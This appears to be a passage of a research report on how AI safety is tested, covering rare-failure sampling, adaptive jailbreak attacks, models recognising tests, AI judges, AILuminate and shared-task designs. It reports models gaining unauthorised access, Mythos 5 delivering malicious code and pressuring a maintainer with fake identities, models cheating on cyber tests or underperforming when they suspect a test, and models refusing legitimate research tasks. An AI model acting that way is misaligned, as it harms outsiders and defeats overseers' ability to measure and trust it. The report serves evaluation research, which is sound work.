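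Serious failures can be much too rare for a test of this size to detect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A random sample of 3,000 of those records would have missed all three cases 94% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search overlooked a batch of records containing a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

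The four cases had a common cause, though. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet even though Claude had been told it had no access. Because failures cluster like this, testers can find more failures by looking where they are likely than by sampling at random. In a UK government test the same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Forty-three runs were enough to reveal the problem because the testers had unintentionally found conditions in which the model failed about a fifth of the time. A hidden test of difficult conditions can therefore find failures that a larger random test would miss, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

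### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their methods in response to a defence, whereas the sentences in a translation test stay the same whatever program translates them. A fixed set of attacks therefore represents what worked in the past.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences had stopped about 99% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but stopped fewer than 5% of the adapted ones.

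These results don't show how much effort a real attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power to find out whether the defences could be broken at all. They also kept to each original paper's test conditions, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. But the gap between 1% and 95% is too wide to be explained by computing power alone.

A hidden set of attacks is better than a public one because developers can't train their systems to block those exact attacks. The hidden set can show that a defence is weak, but a good score doesn't show that the defence is strong. Organisers can deal with this by inviting attackers and giving them the same time and number of attempts against each system. The results are then harder to compare, because one system may face more skilful attackers. Replaying every successful attack against all the systems partly fixes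 this.

### Tests that models recognise

Even if organisers hide every item, a model may still recognise that it is being tested. An unusually tidy prompt, an invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave could reveal the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The models may have succeeded partly by recognising kinds of task, because the test records contained more short questions and the real ones more coding.

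*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models for that effect. The best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary chat records. On prompts that separated the format of a test from its purpose, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had seemed aware did no better than guessing. Those models had mostly learned what a benchmark question looks like. This is mildly good news for organisers, because they can at least change the format of their questions.

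Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the studied models' internal activity, yet more than 93.9% of the models' responses didn't mention being tested. The classifiers may have partly detected format, since the test items came from one benchmark and one collection of chats.

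A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its safety score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the change can go either way. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. A test may therefore overestimate a model's safety if the model thinks it is being graded, and underestimate it if the model thinks the situation is hypothetical.

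#### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into both problems when it studied a failure in its own testing. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

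In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent working on a similar challenge could attack an uninvolved outsider. They ran eight models 200 to 500 times each. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it wrote down when it refrained.

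| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
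| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1% of runs. They were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment (whether they would behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

The lower attack rates may mean that Anthropic made the newer models less willing to attack. The models may instead be just as willing but better at noticing when their conduct is being tested, and behave well when they notice. The figures would be the same in either case, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

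Comparing the runs in which a newer model remarks on being tested with those in which it doesn't would not show whether awareness of the test changes its behaviour. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in how tempting the attack is. A habit of stopping to ask what is going on could even explain both the remarks and the better behaviour, because it makes a model more likely to notice both the signs of a test and the harm it is about to do. Researchers can sometimes suppress a model's internal signs of awareness and see whether its behaviour changes, but this requires access to its internals and alters the model they want to measure.

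The reasons in the table slightly favor a real improvement in the newer Claude models. They also suggest that GPT-5.5's 0% may be due more to obstacles than to restraint. But written reasons are weak evidence, and a clean record doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, or about 3% if its three runs of each scenario tend to have the same result.

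GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how often the model would attack on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

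A hidden test set helps a little with evaluation awareness, since a model can't recognise a question it has never seen. But hidden tests often run on isolated machines, which can make the setting less realistic. UK AISI used to allow its agents internet access because human attackers have it, but now requires a justification.

The best available reply is to build test items from records of real work, and to report how often the model suspected a test and how that changed its behaviour. Anthropic already publishes part of this. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. Readers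 therefore can't adjust the safety results for it.

### Does the score measure the property?

Keeping a test secret does not ensure that it measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment tests often used contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

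Hiding the test items doesn't fix a vague definition, and it prevents outsiders from seeing whether a harmlessness test is about bomb-making or bad language. Organisers can still publish some checks without revealing the items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two: scores on different tests of the same property should agree, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other properties. Safety tests may do badly on the second check. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite research showing that safety scores often rise with general capability, which lets a developer present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

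Refusal shows how a single score can mislead. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and its developer makes it more cautious without making it better at telling them apart. If the model rates how likely each request is to be harmful, and its ratings for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, then refusing 99% of harmful requests means refusing about 17% of harmless ones. If it receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, the change stops 40 more harmful requests a day and turns away about 120,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm is prevented, but a leaderboard that covered only harmful requests would just show an improvement from 95% to 99%.

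A hidden set of harmless requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about killing a computer process, is a good way to test whether a model refuses requests it should answer. Developers can't train the model on those particular questions, and the organisers can publish them later at no risk.

Refusals can also affect how well a test measures other properties. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused legitimate research tasks, so the test couldn't show whether they would have sabotaged those tasks. UK AISI later tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which refused much less often and still made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage. That is stronger evidence of good behaviour, although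 evaluation awareness could have affected the result. UK AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and an ordinary test may never make it that confident.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary of its own work from the July incident and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm someone. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a hidden exam about ethics or cybersecurity rules, because it knew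 that the attack was wrong.

### Mistakes by AI judges

When there are thousands of replies to mark, the judge is often another language model. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used AI judges, and the share is probably higher now.

A study's results can depend on how the replies are scored. Nayan and colleagues scored the same experiment with an AI judge and with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Framing had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons when the AI judge did the scoring, but in only one when the program did. The AI judge is probably more accurate, since a reply can avoid the usual phrases and still give the user nothing harmful, but it may still make many mistakes.

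A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000. People can recheck those 30, but missed failures are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the roughly 2,970 replies the judge passed. If the judge flags none of 3,000 replies but misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

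Even if every participant gets the same judge, it may miss a larger share of harmful replies from some systems than from others. Suppose one model gives harmful replies 2% of the time and another 4%, but the second model's are subtler. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and 45% of the second's, both models will score 1.8%.

The model that judges the results may also be related to a model under test, or be one of them. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, Opus 5 played the simulated environment and classified the outcomes, and was also one of the eight models under test. Favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1% to 60%, but it could affect a close ranking.

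Keeping the judge's instructions secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to its criteria, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. People still need to label a random sample of each system's replies, including some that the judge passed, and organisers need to publish the judge's error rates separately for each system.

### Questions too dangerous to publish

Organisers can't publish detailed questions about making a virus more dangerous, even after the test is over, because a good question with a correct answer would help an attacker. Some cybersecurity questions become safe to publish once the software's makers have fixed the flaw, but biology has no equivalent. Outsiders therefore never get to check the biology questions for mistakes, and there is no reason to assume these start out with fewer errors than FrontierMath did.

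Even a flawless set of questions would measure only part of the danger, because the danger depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure, uplift, is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If 4 of 50 people complete a task without the model and 20 of 50 complete it with the model, the uplift is 5.

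They count the uplift as infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, and treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new ability. That inference is risky in small studies, because even if none of 30 people succeed, the true unaided success rate could still be nearly 10%.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use safer tasks that demand similar skills. As an example of a minimum standard, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on a substitute task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That would leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of doubt for a decision about releasing a model. They also argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so studies should be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would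 be a safety concern.

Hidden questions are clearly useful for showing that a model has an ability, because a model that answers hard questions it can't have seen very probably has the ability they test. The funder Open Philanthropy wants more tests that can "rule in" a serious risk this way, not just rule it out. Testers still need to see how the model got its answers, since UK AISI found that every model in one analysis of its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat. A low score is much less informative, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

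A study can be kept secret and still be reviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government safety institutes register the plans for such studies in access-controlled archives and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. This replaces public scrutiny with the judgement of a few vetted people, who may miss errors that a wider group would catch. It would still improve on current practice, in which developers use tasks and criteria so different that nobody can compare their results.

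### How well the format suits each property

These ratings are judgements about a well-run shared task with a hidden test set. They cover only what a good score would show, because a clear failure is informative for every property in the table.

| Property | Suitability | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Moderate | New requests are easy to write and every system can face the same ones. A good score covers only the kinds of attack in the test, and means little without the false refusal rate. |
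| False refusal | Good | Failures are common enough to count, the correct response is usually clear, and organisers can publish the questions afterwards. |
| Hallucination | Good if there is a source to check against | Errors are common and the material is seldom dangerous. Long or ambiguous answers are harder to mark consistently. |
| Backdoors | Good for comparing detectors, poor for clearing a model | Organisers know the answers because they planted the backdoors. Real attackers can use kinds that were not in the test. |
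| Manipulation of agents | Moderate with live attackers, poor with fixed attacks | A program can often check whether the agent took the harmful action. Attackers adapt, and their skill varies. |
| Deception | Poor | The model may recognise the test, or deceive only when it expects to succeed. The behaviour may also be too rare for a test to catch. |
| Dangerous capability | Moderate for showing that a model has it, poor for showing that it doesn't | Unseen questions make a high score convincing. A low score may reflect weak testing or deliberate underperformance, and outsiders can't check the questions. |

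## Do organised hidden safety tests of leading models work better than public leaderboards?

Most public safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Each developer reported results on a few benchmarks of its own choosing, so buyers could seldom compare two models on the same tests.

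Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford University ran 24 models on five public benchmarks. Anyone can download the questions, but one group outside the AI companies produces every score on the leaderboard, so developers don't grade their own models.

It can't stop the tests from becoming too easy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the results for six developers' models a year after the leaderboard opened:

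| Benchmark | What it tests | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | plainly dangerous requests | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | prompts written to provoke harmful replies | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | refusal of harmless requests that look harmful | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The models' averages over the five tests ranged from 0.84 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, and nearly all the differences come from HarmBench. Without it, the averages range only from 0.95 to 0.98, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.91 with it, matches the leaders. A near-perfect score may mean that a model is safe in this respect, that the questions were easy, or that the model had trained on them. The tests can still serve as a minimum standard, because a failure on a plainly dangerous request would be alarming.

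Other public tests still left room for higher scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives averages from 0.40 to 0.93 for eight models on another Stanford leaderboard. The six models that appear on both leaderboards finished in the same order, apart from a tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on the first leaderboard. This agreement suggests that the public scores were still informative about these models, all of which their developers have since replaced. Stanford also worked quickly, including a version of Claude dated 29 September in its release of 2 October 2025.

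A safety benchmark can measure general capability rather than safety, even if no model is near the top score. In 2024 Ren and colleagues used ordinary ability tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with it. But capability doesn't explain every safety score, since Grok-4 was among the most capable models of its day and came last on both Stanford leaderboards.

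Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, audits a benchmark one prompt at a time to help researchers find out which abilities it measures. Outsiders need results for individual prompts to do this. They can generate these themselves for a public benchmark, but the organisers of hidden tests usually withhold them.

Rewriting the questions would show whether developers had tuned their models to the published versions, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic. This is harder with safety prompts because a new wording may also be a better attack. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve harmful prompts step by step. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. This is good evidence that fixed prompts understate what a persistent attacker could do, but not that models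 were overfitted, because the software was looking for wordings that worked. A fair check for overfitting would need new prompts of the same difficulty, written without trying them on the models first.

### AILuminate

MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, is probably the closest thing to a shared task with a hidden test set for whole chatbots. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) released all 43,090 prompts from the preliminary version. They expected to hide some prompts in later versions, because models might be trained on them and developers might tune to them. They also warned that secrecy could reduce trust in the benchmark and slow other people's research.

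*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. This version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, divided equally among 12 kinds of harm. Some imitate naive users who ask directly for something harmful, and others imitate users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. The official set is confidential, and MLCommons keeps a reserve of unused prompts to rotate into it.

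MLCommons' pages disagree about whether any hidden prompts are public and about the benchmark's version number. *Technical Users* describes the downloadable sample as part of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the hidden prompts are public. This is probably a mistake, since *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* and the technical paper both say that the sample comes from the practice set. The product page gives the version as 1.0 and the FAQ gives it as 1.1, although MLCommons requires developers to state the version when they publish a result.

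#### How the judges turn replies into grades

A group of language models judges whether each reply breaks the rules. Some are safety filters that MLCommons trained further on human-labelled replies, and others are general models with special instructions. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise install the same models as a filter and get a perfect score. People check a small share of the verdicts.

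The grade depends on the share of replies that the judges flag. MLCommons divides this share by that of a reference system, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If the reference system has 2% of its replies flagged, the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of replies | up to 0.1% |
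| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

A relative scale is easy for buyers to understand, but the standard rises as small models improve, so an unchanged chatbot can get a lower grade in a later version.

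Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few harmful replies as possible, accepting that they would wrongly flag many safe ones. They argue that this affects the grades much less because the reference system's score has the same bias. But dividing a system's score by the reference system's score doesn't cancel an error that adds to both.

Suppose the judges catch every harmful reply but also flag 2% of safe ones. If the reference system truly fails 2% of the time and a chatbot fails 0.5%, the true ratio of the chatbot's failure rate to the reference system's is 0.25, which would earn a grade of Very Good. But the measured rates are about 4% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.63, so the chatbot is graded only Good.

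The top grade is even more sensitive, because it allows only 12 flagged replies in 12,000. If the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of safe replies, even a flawless chatbot will usually miss that grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

Only harmful replies count against a system in the MLCommons test, so a system that refused every request could get top marks. MLCommons acknowledges this but expects such systems to be rare. Stanford's public leaderboard handles the problem better because it includes XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests.

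#### Which systems have grades

The English version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, all from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b was graded above GPT-4o, so capability evidently didn't determine the order. Two Mistral models appear both with and without a filter on their output, and the filter raised each from Fair to Good. A buyer learns more from that comparison than from one more ranked system, because it separates the model's contribution from the filter's.

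Developers can also opt out of hidden tests. The French version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades three systems and lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. xAI's absence is notable because Stanford tested a later xAI model, Grok-4, and ranked it last. A public leaderboard can include a model without its developer's consent if someone can get access to it. MLCommons at least names the systems that opted out, whereas a team's withdrawal from a shared task often goes unrecorded.

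MLCommons has tested many more systems than it has named. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 systems across its benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) announced grades for an expanded set of systems that May, but it withheld the names of all 39 systems in its draft test of jailbreak resistance. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 got a lower grade under attack than on plain harmful prompts, and six of those fell by two grades. This supports the view that ordinary safety grades overstate how safe chatbots are, but without the names, readers can't use the results to choose between systems.

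#### Who pays, and who sees the prompts

Sponsors fund AILuminate, and the working group that designed it includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first release, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and offered to include its sponsors. MLCommons defends this arrangement by saying that the process was open, that outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that developers have little long-term reason to cheat. The first two points are reasonable safeguards, but the third is weak because a developer with a product to sell may care more about this year's grade than about the benchmark's future.

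Commercial safety testing is growing. MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme will offer developers practice and official tests as a service, and turn the results into a risk label for buyers. Organisers who depend on developers as customers have some reason to avoid harsh grades. But its rules let MLCommons permanently ban a system from the benchmark if the developer tunes it to the test's topics or advertises its grade for a version that MLCommons didn't test.

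The official prompts are hidden from the public, but not necessarily from the developer. MLCommons tests systems over the internet, so a company that runs its own model receives every prompt. ARC Prize and FrontierMath have the same problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google and several partners to solve it. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside sealed hardware that hid the model from the testers and the prompts from Google.

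*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. Staff at the research institute AVERI judged the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. This was an advance on a 2024 pilot, which had used five questions and the long-obsolete GPT-2.

The seal still depended on trust in Google. The testers couldn't inspect all the code because Google's software for running the model was partly proprietary. A Google service also verified that the hardware was running the agreed programs, and half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google. The paper gives no safety scores, so nobody can tell whether the model would have scored differently on an ordinary test. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review rather than computing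 power.

#### Practice scores and official scores

AILuminate could provide unusually direct evidence on overfitting. MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from one pool and balanced the two sets, so a system should score about the same on both. A system tuned to the practice prompts would tend to score better on those.

MLCommons' FAQ gives no figures for the gap between practice and official grades, though MLCommons invites any developer whose two grades differ greatly to get in touch. Developers may use practice scores internally but can't publish them under the AILuminate name. This rule stops companies from advertising a practice score as an official one, but it also keeps the public from seeing the comparison that would best show whether hiding the prompts matters.

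A small gap wouldn't settle the question either. If suppliers write several variants of one prompt, a random draw can put some in the practice set and others in the official set. A system tuned to the practice variants would then do better on the official ones without being safer in general. Organisers can avoid this by keeping all the variants of a prompt in the same set.

### Several institutes testing the same model

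In a shared task, one group of organisers tests many systems. Governments have tried the reverse, with several AI safety institutes jointly testing the same models. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first attempt, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a proof-of-concept test of one model.

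In the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) aimed to learn whether results change with the language of the test and how AI judges compare with human ones. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists participants from Europe, Asia, Africa, North America and Australia. The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) records that three members of the network ran its cybersecurity tests.

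Results in the third exercise varied widely by model, language and kind of risk. UK AISI reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The overall rate in English was about 40%, slightly better than in other languages, but this advantage disappeared or reversed for some models and kinds of risk. A single average for "non-English safety" would therefore mislead a buyer in a particular country.

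The best pass rate in the earlier chatbot exercise was about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the difference between their results is not a measured decline. It is consistent with Gray Swan's contests, in which agents failed often, and is a reason not to choose an agent based on its chat scores.

These figures compare languages and models. To measure how much the results depend on the tester, two institutes would have to give the same model the same prompts in the same language and score its replies separately. If their results differed, they would need to share their prompts and scoring rules to find out why. By February 2026, the network had agreed on principles of reproducibility and transparency but was still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations*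 (2026).

### Company rankings and government tests

Companies that sell AI security also test models, but their results are hard to interpret without details of the tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had resisted all the jailbreak attempts made by Holistic AI, a risk and compliance firm. If the firm had made 100 independent attempts, the model could still fail up to 3% of the time under the same conditions. All 22 models in Gray Swan's contest that year failed repeatedly when large numbers of people attacked them.

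Cisco (2026), which runs its own security leaderboard, argues that common benchmarks, including AILuminate, understate the danger because they send a model only one message at a time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, so the criticism is sound. But Cisco sells products that protect AI systems and benefits when buyers think the models are unsafe, while a developer's own tests are biased towards making its models look safe.

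A non-profit tester has less of either incentive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, describes attacking several leading models with the same toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI built the leaderboard because developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. That comparison can show an improvement, but a buyer can't use it to judge which company's model is more secure.

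Government institutes can test models before release, when the results can still affect the decision to launch. The public has often learned little from these tests. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that UK AISI had published results for five models without naming them, and that outsiders couldn't corroborate pre-release tests by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. UK AISI has since become more open, and its 2026 reports name the models tested, including Mythos 5. But institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation for early access, and may hesitate to publish embarrassing results for fear of losing it.

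The US government has the infrastructure for something closer to a shared task. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers voluntary tests on hidden data, with the same metrics and scoring for every participant. Its first three tasks cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so it doesn't yet produce results on safety.

### How the formats compare

None of these programmes compared how accurately a public benchmark, a private test and a shared task measured the safety of the same models, so the ratings below are judgements based on indirect evidence. Private tests include those run by companies and government institutes.

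| | Public leaderboard | Private test | Shared task with a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to leakage | Poor. Anyone can train on the questions. | Moderate. Few people see the questions, but the developer may receive them. | Good for a first round if the organisers run the models, moderate if developers do. |
| Comparability | Good if one group runs every model, poor if developers report their own scores. | Poor between testers, who choose their own prompts and judges. | Good within a round, weaker between rounds. |
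| Outside checking | Good. Anyone can repeat the test or find its mistakes. | Poor unless the tester publishes its methods and results. | Moderate. Organisers can release most questions afterwards. |
| Speed | A few days for a new model. | Fast enough to use before release. | Usually months, because everyone follows one schedule. |
| Cost | Low for each new model. | High, and each tester pays again. | High for the organisers, but all participants share the result. |
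| Breadth of participation | Wide. Developers needn't volunteer. | Narrow. Access often depends on an agreement. | Wide for safety tools, so far narrow for leading models. |

AILuminate falls between the last two columns. Like a shared task, it has common hidden prompts and a neutral scorer, but it has no fixed rounds, and developers don't have to explain how they got their grades. Other researchers therefore don't get the reports that would help them learn from the test.

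Public leaderboards deserve more credit than their reputation for contamination suggests, partly because outsiders who suspect a faulty question or a biased judge can rerun the test and publish a correction. Developers whose systems AILuminate grades can't see which official prompts those systems failed, so they would struggle to show that a grade was wrong. Stanford's leaderboards also show that neutral scoring doesn't require secrecy. For questions that are safe to publish, a public test run by an independent group may be the better choice until models score near the maximum.

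The case for hidden tests is strongest when a good score matters to buyers or regulators, because developers then have the most to gain from tuning to known questions. How much they actually gain is still unclear. MLCommons could help answer this with little effort by publishing the difference between practice and official scores, even without naming the developers.

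## How would a safety shared task be designed and run?

Researchers have published two detailed plans for testing AI models the way schools and professions examine people. Organisers could adapt either plan to safety, though neither is mainly about it.

### Two plans for an exam

In March 2026 Cruz and Aji proposed an "LLM Olympiad" for large language models, in which the organisers invite the public to submit tasks and a small committee chooses and edits them. The committee then encrypts the tasks and publishes the encrypted file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Any change to the file would change the hash, so outsiders can later check that nobody altered the tasks, but they can't use it to check whether anyone leaked them.

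Developers submit a final version of their model before scoring starts. The organisers then run every entry in the same harness, and afterwards release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

The organisers of an ordinary shared task announce the problem months ahead, but in the Olympiad even the type of task is secret. A model might have to extract facts from incident reports, or answer questions from documents that don't always contain the answer. To keep this fair, the organisers publish a syllabus with the input and output formats, time limits and scoring rules.

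The other plan is a proctored exam that runs all year. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called PeerBench, which has a prototype online. It relies on a network of validators, people with verified credentials who write private tests and review each other's work. A validator lodges a hash of a new test, and the test goes to every registered model. At least three reviewers rate the test from −1 to 2. The server keeps a limited stock of live tests and regularly retires some, publishing them so that anyone can check them. Validators would also put down a deposit that they would lose for misconduct.

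Each test counts towards a model's score according to this formula, with a minimum of zero:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, author's reputation / 100).

A test that reviewers rate 0 gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200, while a test rated 1 gets 0.7 if its author has no reputation. The poor test counts almost as much as the better one. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, so the only reviewer to notice a flaw loses some. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and it should be changed for safety tests.

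The plans differ most in timing. Wohnig and colleagues write that the fairest score requires secret tests that predate the models, are taken by every model at the same time, and are never reused. The Olympiad comes close to this, but a developer that misses one event has to wait for the next. PeerBench's prototype scores new models immediately, so a company can train its second model on a live test that its first model has already received. Wohnig and colleagues concede that this allows contamination and propose reserving some tests for synchronised rounds.

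Cruz and Aji concede that sealed tasks may still resemble text on the web, that a faulty harness would affect every entry, and that a small set of tasks may favour some models by chance. Their plan also needs organisers whom everyone trusts. They report no pilot, so their evidence shows that existing tests have problems but not that the Olympiad would fix them.

### The nearest thing to a pilot

No full LLM Olympiad seems to have taken place since, but a series of mathematics tests called First Proof has used most of the same elements. In February 2026 its organisers released ten problems whose solutions had not been published and let anyone try them. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the answers were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much of the work the AI had done without human help.

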